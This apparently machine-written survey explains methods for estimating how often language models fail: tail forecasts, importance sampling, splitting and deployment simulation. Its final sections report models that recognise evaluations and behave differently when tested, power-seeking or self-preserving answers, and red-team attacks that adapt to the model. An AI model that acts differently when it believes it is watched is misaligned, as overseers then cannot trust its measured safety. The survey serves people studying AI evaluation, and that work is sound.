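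HiBayES and HIP-LLM did about equally well in a simulation where the true pass rate was 58.6%. With the true use mix and 1,900 simulated tests, HiBayES estimated 57.5%, and the medians from HIP-LLM's priors ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. A method with separate uniform priors and no pooling gave 57.8%. HIP-LLM's range of medians missed the true value, but its wider 90% interval (54.5% to 61.0%) included it. In a second simulation with ten times as many tests, HIP-LLM's printed medians with the true mix (57.8% to 58.0%) are below its entire printed 90% interval (58.3% to 60.2%). That is impossible, so the second simulation can't show which method is more accurate.

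The evidence for pooling itself is better. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on question sets and on a benchmark for agents. The methods that ignored the grouping of tasks gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they weren't. Pooled Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped moved a quarter as much as those from resampling whole groups of tasks. However, stable estimates can still be inaccurate, and with very little data some of the stability comes from the prior.

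### Nine substances and 270 calls

Tunctürk and colleagues used HIP-LLM in November 2026 to test whether three models are more reliable than one. They studied a pipeline that reads a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns its official hazard codes. An output counted as correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly. Each of the three models read saved pages for nine substances ten times. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons. In a second configuration, the system kept each hazard code that a majority of the models reported.

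They grouped the substances by whether they had one hazard code (two substances) or several (seven), and assumed that these groups made up 20% and 80% of use, respectively. This grouping would be awkward in practice because a developer would need the hazard codes to sort a log of incoming requests, and the pipeline is supposed to find those codes.

The envelopes for the failure rate were very different depending on whether the analysis counted calls or substances:

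| System | Failed calls | Envelope, counting calls | Envelope, counting substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Majority vote, calculated | – | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |
| Majority vote, observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 0.4% to 32.2% |

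The calculated row combines the three models' separate results, assuming that the models fail independently and that the voting step fails once in 1,000 inputs. By this calculation, voting is much safer than using Qwen or Gemini alone but no better than using GPT-5-mini alone. GPT-5-mini almost never fails, so the vote goes wrong mainly when Qwen and Gemini both fail. If the voting step failed on 5% of inputs, the vote's envelope would be 8.3% to 10.8%, and voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

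The observed votes did slightly better than the calculation predicted. If their failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen would have failed together about three times on the substances with several codes, but they never did. This is weak evidence that their failures are unrelated, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three, and there was a 4/7 probability that these wouldn't overlap by chance. The only wrong vote came when Gemini was unavailable, which the calculation hadn't allowed for. Qwen left out a code, so the two remaining models disagreed.

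Because the failures cluster by substance, ten calls on one substance give much less information than one call on each of ten substances. By the rule for clean runs, 90 independent passes would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3.3%, while nine would put it at 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis counting each substance once, as a failure if most of its calls failed. The order of the systems stayed the same, but the envelopes for GPT-5-mini and the majority vote overlapped almost completely. If one wrong vote is enough to fail a substance, the observed envelope for voting becomes 11.6% to 40.1%. The researchers didn't choose the nine substances at random, and nine are too few to show whether voting beats the best single model.

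Uncertainty about the use mix had a smaller effect. When the share of single-code substances could range from 5% to 35%, instead of being fixed at 20%, the calculated envelope for voting widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Counting substances instead of calls widened it to about 36 points. For this pipeline, testing more substances would narrow the estimate far more than keeping a better usage log.

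## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

If a model passes a thousand tests with no failures, a tester can put an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. The model could still fail three million times in a billion requests. Lowering the bound takes more tests, because each one shows only whether the model passed or failed. A tester can get more information from each input x by measuring f(x), the model's chance of failing on x, which can be above zero even if every sampled output passed. That information may be enough to estimate the rate of failures that no test has produced.

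### The chance of failing on one input

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the failure is one particular output, f(x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the tester can calculate it without generating any text. For example, if each token in a ten-token output has a probability of 1/4, the model will produce that output about once in a million attempts.

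Most failures can take many forms, so the tester has to sample many outputs for the same input and count the failures. This takes a lot of compute and gives an imprecise estimate. Even if 100 outputs for one input all pass, f(x) could still be as high as 3%. And if the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs, an f(x) of zero will look like 0.1%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call f(x) the *elicitation probability*. They use it to forecast three things about a large number n of future inputs:

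- the largest f(x) among them;
- the share of inputs whose f(x) exceeds some threshold, such as 50%;
- the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each input once, which is 1 − (1 − f(x₁)) × … × (1 − f(xₙ)).

### From ten scores to a forecast

Let Q(n) be the value of f(x) that one input in n reaches or exceeds. After 1,000 tests, the highest measured f(x) is a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but no test result directly shows Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues estimate it in five steps:

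1. Measure f(x) for m test inputs.
2. Convert each value to a score, ψ = −log(−log f(x)), using natural logarithms. An f(x) of one in a million gives −2.63, 1% gives −1.53 and 50% gives 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share S of all inputs that score at least as high as i/m.
4. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
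5. Set S to 1/n, solve for the score, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign on b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of values above a high enough threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls roughly in a straight line. In terms of f(x), this means −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

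Suppose a tester measures f(x) on 1,000 inputs. The highest value is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through only these two points. Going from the top 1% of inputs to the top 0.1% changes the power of ten from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold cut in the fraction of inputs multiplies the exponent by 2/3.

| Number of inputs n | Q(n) | Source |
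|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Tenth-highest test value |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Highest test value |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the model had answered each of the 1,000 test inputs once, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about one in 6,000. Based on the line, the model has about a 10% chance of failing at least once if it answers 100,000 inputs once each. That is six times the risk from a single input at Q(100,000), because many inputs with a slightly lower f(x) add to it.

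Each of n inputs has a 1/n chance of reaching Q(n), so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Q(n) is therefore not an upper limit for the worst of the n inputs.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. In most experiments, f(x) was the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses harmful answers with any other wording. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest f(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

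| Forecast of the largest f(x) | Line through the ten highest | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses may not matter in practice, since some of the probabilities were far below one in a trillion.

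All these figures describe the worst input, not the average failure rate. The chance of at least one failure is closer to what an operator wants to know. Forecasts of that chance over up to 500,000 uses, made from 1,000 prompts, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

In a more realistic but smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each prompt and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst prompt fell to 0.17 powers of ten, probably in part because the smallest nonzero f(x) measurable with 500 samples is 0.2%, which leaves less room for error. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's f(x) would exceed 50%.

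The method also worked for inputs that nobody had designed to cause failures. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give a model a role, such as medical assistant) and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

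### Why the forecast usually errs high

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks down the forecast's error, which is the predicted score minus the score of the worst input that actually occurs in use. The error equals the sum of a rank term, a curvature term and a remainder, minus a term for rare kinds of input that the tests missed.

The *rank term* comes from using only ten points, and it is positive on average even if the true tail is straight. Its average size is 0.79 when the use set is 10 times as large as the test set, 1.53 when it is 100 times as large and 2.26 when it is 1,000 times as large. The unit is the amount by which the score rises when n grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is 0.18 in the example above. If the true tail followed the example's line exactly, the average forecast score for 100,000 inputs would correspond to an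 f(x) of 5.9%, and the average score of the actual worst input to 2.5%.

Part of the reason is that the method fits the logarithm of the share to the score, then inverts the line to predict the score. When the points don't lie exactly on a line, the predicted score always rises faster with n than it would if the method fitted the score to the logarithm of the share.

The *curvature term* depends on the model. The forecast is too high if high scores become scarce faster than the line implies, and too low if they become scarce more slowly. Using more than ten scores can remove the rank term's upward bias, but the line must then fit a longer stretch of the tail, so curvature matters more.

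For a safety assessment, erring high is the better direction. The term for missing kinds of input can outweigh it.

### A rare kind of input that the tests missed

Suppose one input in 10,000 is of a kind on which the model fails half the time, and the rest behave as in the example. A sample of 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of containing none of these inputs. If it contains none, the tester fits the line to ordinary inputs alone and forecasts a 10% chance of any failure in 100,000 requests. But those requests will include about ten of the rare kind, which will cause about five failures.

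In general, if the rare kind makes up a share ε of inputs, the chance that it is missing from m tests but present in N uses is

(1 − ε)^m × (1 − (1 − ε)^N).

This is close to 1 when mε is far below 1 and Nε is well above it. Adjusting the line cannot help, because the ten scores contain no information about the missing kind. The upper bound from passed tests still allows for it. In the example, the rare kind adds 0.005% to the failure rate, far below the 0.3% bound from 1,000 passes. The forecast is much lower than the bound because it assumes that the untested inputs continue the pattern of the tested ones.

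Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model (training it further) to make its tail easier to forecast. In each training step, they randomly divide a pool of inputs into a test set and a use set, make the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. On its own, this procedure often makes a model predictable by making it worse, so they block any adjustment that would raise the risk on an input.

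In the first experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a one-word password secret. Each password had 1,870 prompts that tried to extract it, and only six were highly effective. A test set of 44 prompts would usually contain none of the six, while a use set of 891 would contain about three. On passwords that the model hadn't seen in training, fine-tuning reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold. Ordinary training against leaks made the model equally safe but reduced the error less than 20-fold, and it changed the model's other behaviour over a hundred times as much. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the improvement was only about 1.4-fold over three runs, mainly because the original forecasts were already better.

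The second experiment used a program that steers through an eight-by-eight grid, where about one layout in 650 was full of traps. Fine-tuning improved the forecast 14-fold, and ordinary training improved it 15-fold. After a simple correction based on past forecast errors, the improvements rose to 52-fold for fine-tuning and 26-fold for ordinary training.

Both experiments included the rare kind of input in the training pool. A developer who doesn't know which rare kind is missing can't do the same, and Schwarzer and Niekum leave open whether the method works for rare kinds that arise naturally.

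They also checked the forecast on WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. They scored the conversations in five ways, including reply length, a toxicity rating and the probability that the reply starts with an offensive word. They then used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The rank term alone would make the forecast too high by 0.79 units. The actual average errors ranged from 2.46 units too high, for toxicity, to 0.66 too low, for a measure of how improbable the whole reply was. On several scores, the forecast line seemed to run past a ceiling that the real values couldn't exceed. Real tails vary, so no single correction would fit all five scores. The check also doesn't show how well the method forecasts harm, because none of the scores is a confirmed failure.

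### Importance sampling

A tester can also generate the rare failures on purpose and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling, which an earlier section used to correct for a test mix that differed from the use mix. Here the tester chooses a distribution q, called the *proposal*, in which failures are common. The tester samples from q and weights each failure y by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the total number of samples.

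Suppose a model can fail on a prompt in two ways. It produces output A with probability 9 in 10 million and output B with probability 1 in 10 million, so f(x) is one in a million. A proposal produces A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time, so each A gets a weight of 0.000003 and each B a weight of 0.000001. A typical run of 1,000 samples from the proposal has 300 As and 100 Bs, and the weighted average is exactly one in a million. If the 1,000 samples were drawn directly from the model, they would almost certainly contain no failures.

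The estimate depends heavily on the choice of proposal. Suppose a different proposal produces B 40% of the time but A only once in 100,000 samples. In 99% of runs, the 1,000 samples include no A, and the estimate is about one in 10 million, which is ten times too low. In nearly all the other runs, A appears once, and its weight is so large that the estimate is about 90 times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but a tester who makes only one run will probably see about 400 failures with identical weights and have no reason to doubt the result.

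Long outputs make this harder, because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the proposal makes each of 50 tokens 10% less likely than the real model does, the weight is nearly 200.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a model that always chooses its most probable next token would output a particular token on random inputs from a known distribution. They considered tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To check the estimates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through very small models.

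Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Two of them use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token, but for the rarest tokens they often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A third method splits each of the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token, into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations. But the method treats the two parts as independent, which they aren't, and it tends to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

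### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of a series of more common steps towards it. The tester starts with 1,000 samples, scores how close each one is to failing, and keeps the 100 closest. The tester then copies those 100, varies the copies slightly, and repeats the process with the new samples. If it takes six rounds of keeping one sample in ten to reach a failure, the estimate is (1/10)^6, or one in a million. This takes several thousand samples, plus the work of varying them, while direct sampling would need about 100 million to find 100 failures.

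Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations. Their score is the margin by which the model rates the target token above every other token, and a failure occurs when the margin reaches zero. On three models with one, two and four layers, this method was closer to the true probabilities on average than the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on the penalty for each kind of error. The recombination method tended to overestimate, which became an advantage when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

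Splitting has its own bias, because it creates new activations using a fitted formula for how activations are distributed, and that formula is only approximate. Some of the activations it creates may not correspond to any text a user could type.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split partly written outputs instead. The model writes many answers to one prompt in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups similar answers, copies some and drops others, and adjusts their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

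Suppose 100 partial answers have a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look as if they might turn toxic. The method could continue 50 copies of those two and keep 50 of the other 98. The 50 copies still have a total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of the copies end in a failure and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 0.002.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the answers, but bad grouping makes individual runs useless. In a test with a small story-writing model, the toxic outcome had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, and 91% of runs with random grouping estimated it as zero. Grouping by a toxicity score from the beginning was less efficient than direct sampling, because it is hard to predict a story's ending from its first few words. Grouping by the model's internal activations at first and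 by the toxicity score later worked best, making each sample worth about two direct samples.

Even then, the results of single runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The reference value is also uncertain because it is based on only 13 failures in about a million direct samples. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, which includes the average estimate of every method except random grouping, so closeness to the reference can't be used to tell which of those methods is best.

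The outputs from this approach stay useful if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until failures were nearly seven times as common, the same samples still gave estimates within 15% of the reference, and mostly within 3%. Two importance-sampling methods, whose proposals were designed for the original definition, gave estimates about 60% too low.

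### Sampling from an altered model

Several methods from 2026 use a version of the model that produces the failure much more often, either as the proposal distribution for importance sampling or as a starting point for extrapolation.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains an altered copy of the model to serve as the proposal. The training needs a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely but doesn't have to define the failure. If the signal misses some ways of failing, the proposal may rarely produce them, which causes the same problem as the missing output A above.

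Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They mostly chose harmless events, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the output, because the true probabilities of these events can be calculated precisely. For each output, the tester adds up the token's probability at each step until it first appears. The average of these sums is exactly the event's probability, and every output contributes to the average even if the token never appears. Counting appearances instead would take about 100 billion outputs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

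For single-token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for a typical event of this kind were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues also tried a method by Dorman and colleagues that searches by repeatedly changing parts of an output, but it found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

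*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rare failure rates using two versions of a model, from before and after safety training or from two stages of it. It measures the failure rate in an altered model that fails often, then extrapolates back to the safer versions, assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly between them. The failures tested were insecure pieces of code written by versions of Qwen3-8B, and the rarest occurred a few times in 100,000 outputs. Each estimate used about 1,000 graded outputs, plus others that didn't need grading, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count.

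They also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling, which allowed a direct comparison with extrapolation. Both methods worked well on short code that could fail in only one way. On longer code that could fail in several ways, the reweighted estimates ranged from 77 times too low to 11 times too high, while the extrapolated ones ranged from 8 times too low to 5 times too high. In the worst case for reweighting, the altered model had produced none of the failing programs found by the direct count. When it had produced nearly all of them, reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation. An assessor can't tell in advance which situation applies, because that requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

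| Method | What it needs | Rarest events in its tests | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | f(x) for a sample of inputs | The worst of 90,000 inputs | Misses rare kinds of input; ten scores can mislead |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | The exact probability of every input | About 1 in a billion | Often returns zero |
| Splitting activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Access to activations and a formula for their distribution | About 1 in a billion | Large errors for some tokens |
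| Splitting partial outputs (Liu and colleagues) | A way to tell which partial outputs are promising | About 1 in 100,000 | Single runs vary widely |
| Importance sampling from an altered copy (Yang and colleagues) | A training signal related to the failure | About 1 in a billion | Undercounts ways of failing that the copy rarely produces |
| Extrapolation from an altered model (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions | A few in 100,000 | Fails if the line bends |

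### Known inputs and a reachable tail

The last three methods in the table estimate f(x) for a fixed prompt. One prompt's failure rate, such as one in ten million attempts, doesn't give the failure rate in use. Parulekar and Liu suggest using precise estimates of f(x) as data for a tail forecast, but the forecast would still require a sample of inputs from the use distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that test inputs and future inputs come from the same distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The benchmark from Wu and Hilton avoids the problem by drawing each token of an input independently from a known distribution, which produces text unlike anything a user would write.

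The methods also need some sign of a failure before it happens. A tail forecast needs tested inputs that bring the model measurably closer to failing than others do. Splitting needs partial progress that it can score, and importance sampling needs a proposal that can produce every important way of failing. Suppose a model fails if and only if a prompt contains one particular 12-character code. If one request in ten million contains the code, the model will fail about 100 times in a billion requests. A tester who measures f(x) on 1,000 ordinary requests will almost certainly get zero every time, so there is no tail to extend. Splitting has no progress to score because no ordinary prompt is closer to failure than any other, and a tester who doesn't know the code can't build a proposal around it.

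## Where do real inputs break the assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones?

Every estimate so far assumes that one set of inputs can stand in for another, such as tests for users' requests or this month's traffic for next month's. Recent studies have measured cases where this assumption fails. In June 2026, OpenAI also published a direct check of the assumption, using old conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

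### Tests chosen for difficulty

If testers pick inputs because models fail on them, a test can't trade places with an ordinary user's request. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI still compares models on difficult requests from real use, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give results for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, on these prompts and in ChatGPT:

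| Kind of failure | Share of Challenging Prompts failed | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

For sexual content, the failure rate on the difficult prompts is about 60 times the rate in actual use. For violence, it is about 1,200 times, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. The last two rows show that difficult prompts can also make a model look safer than it is.

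Reweighting by kind of input can't fix this, because the testers chose the prompts by their results. Williams and colleagues instead fitted a line for each category, relating three earlier models' scores on the prompts to those models' failure rates in use, and applied it to GPT-5.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies rather than 11.4.

Benchmarks of harmful requests also differ from ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

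### Related tests that count as fewer

Benchmark authors often write many questions about one passage or from one template. A model that fails one question will probably fail others in the same group, so two failures in one group are more likely than two failures in different groups. Swapping questions between groups therefore changes the probability of a given record of passes and failures, so the questions aren't exchangeable.

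The usual correction is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed for surveys in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). With m questions in each group, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between groups. If questions in the same group are no more alike than any others, ρ is 0. If they always give the same result, ρ is 1. The number of questions divided by the design effect is the *effective sample size*. For 1,000 questions in 40 groups of 25, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The questions are then worth about 294 independent ones, and the error bars are 1.8 times as wide. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which make a similar adjustment directly from the scores in each group.

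De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *DiagnosticIQ*, using an industrial maintenance benchmark they generated from only 118 expert-written rules. They analysed 5,180 questions, about 45 per rule, and estimated ρ at about 0.90 and the design effect at about 40. They calculated that the questions are worth about 130 independent ones, which widens the 95% interval around an accuracy of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

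The correction looks too large. If ρ were 0.90, a model would answer nearly all or nearly none of the questions correctly for almost every rule. On average, accuracy was at most 10% or at least 90% for only 19% of the rules. De Silva and colleagues also report that accuracy varied between rules with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. For a model with 75% accuracy, that implies a ρ of about 0.25, a design effect of about 12 and an interval of ±4 points, which is still more than three times as wide as the uncorrected interval.

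The effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median, but about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Kaur likewise warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for passed tests, and recommends a model in which each group has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution.

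Suppose all 1,000 questions in the example above pass. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30% if the questions are treated as independent, 1.0% if they are treated as 294 independent questions, and about 0.61% under the model with a separate rate for each group. The last two figures depend on ρ, which the tester can't estimate from this run because there are no failures to form clusters. The tester has to take ρ from earlier models or assume a value.

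### Rewordings that should not matter

Most benchmarks ask each question in only one wording, on the assumption that any other wording with the same meaning would give the same result. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested this assumption on eight open-weight models, using about 20 rewordings of each problem. On a set of school maths problems, Phi-4 got 93.4% right in the original wording. It answered at least one wording correctly for 99.2% of the problems, but answered every wording correctly for only 38.2%. In one problem, Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books, but when the same facts were presented as a series of questions, it replied that it didn't have enough information.

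The 38.2% is less alarming than it sounds. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each of 21 wordings correctly, it would get all 21 right only 34% of the time, and more wordings would lower that figure. Someone estimating the failure rate needs the average over the wordings people use, not the worst case.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such averages for 13 models, although its rewordings also came from a language model. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Many of these differences cancelled out, so accuracy usually changed by five percentage points or less.

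A small change in accuracy can be a large change in the failure rate. On the school maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.6%, so its failure rate doubled from 5.1% to 10.4%. All 13 models did worse on average across the wordings of these problems than on the originals, which suggests the original wording isn't typical. Some of the drop may come from rewordings that changed the question, because human checkers agreed that the two versions asked the same thing in only 92% to 98% of cases.

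Some failures are less sensitive to wording. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models bring up stored memories where they don't belong. When the researchers reworded 50 cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate fell from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%.

### Users and attackers who adapt

The usual formulas assume that the next input doesn't depend on how the model handled the last one. Attackers break this assumption by changing each prompt in response to the previous answer. Kaur argues that a hundred such prompts from one expert count as one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over.

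One trial of this kind can still be strong evidence. Kaur gives an example with made-up rates, in which an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Shifting the odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor would take about 4,400 passes on a fixed benchmark. But if the attack succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure would lower the odds by only a third.

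Attackers also share prompts that work. Suppose a model fails half the time on a prompt that makes up one in 10 million requests. If the prompt spreads online and grows to one in 10,000 requests, its contribution to the failure rate rises from 0.05 to 50 per million, although the model hasn't changed.

Ordinary users adapt too, but there is less evidence about how much this matters. Williams and colleagues came closest to measuring it. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use and from GPT-5.2's, and the rates of misbehaviour differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. That factor reflects every difference between the two sets of conversations, not just users' adaptation to the new model.

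### Change over time

If inputs are exchangeable, their dates carry no information. Williams and colleagues checked this by tracking how often models misbehaved each week. In the typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, though the largest differences came with new models. OpenAI also updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during those months, so changes in how people used the models may explain only part of the variation.

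Inputs from a single week therefore form a group, like questions about a single passage. A thousand conversations from one week in March may give a precise estimate of the failure rate for that week but a much less precise one for June.

### Agents whose earlier steps matter

An agent's actions change the inputs it receives next. Once it deletes a file, every later step happens without that file, so step 3 and step 40 aren't interchangeable, and a run with hundreds of steps is still one test. Testers also can't simply start a new model in the middle of an old model's run, because the new model might never have reached that situation.

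Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. To test realism, they asked a model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, the model chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original run, the codebase from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

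Agents can also behave realistically in these simulations. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated versions of its own runs as in the real ones. This is encouraging for coding, but all the runs were internal, and OpenAI had the complete code for them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell tests from real requests may treat them differently, even when they pose the same problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of tests. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

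Recognising a test affects the estimate only if it changes what the model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

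Other tests have understated the failure rate. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, cited in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models misbehaved more often when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested. A tester who knows only that a model recognises the test therefore can't tell whether the measured failure rate is too high or too low. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

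More realistic tests can help, but the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that it may be impossible to stop models from recognizing some tests. Many of the most dangerous failures could occur only in high-stakes jobs that nobody gives to models yet, so a model that knows this has good reason to suspect a test when it is given such a job.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

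OpenAI's *deployment simulation* avoids most of these cues by reusing real conversations. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, count the replies that show each known kind. These rates are the forecast.
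5. After release, use the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare.

The forecast assumes that conversations with the old model can stand in for conversations with the new one, so comparing the forecast with the real rates tests that assumption directly.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. They registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After improving the simulation, they registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

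They succeeded most clearly at predicting the direction of large changes. Across nine kinds of forbidden content, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in seven. (Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because the score for extremism was always 0.0%.) Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts that the team froze in advance, but the simulation got all four right.

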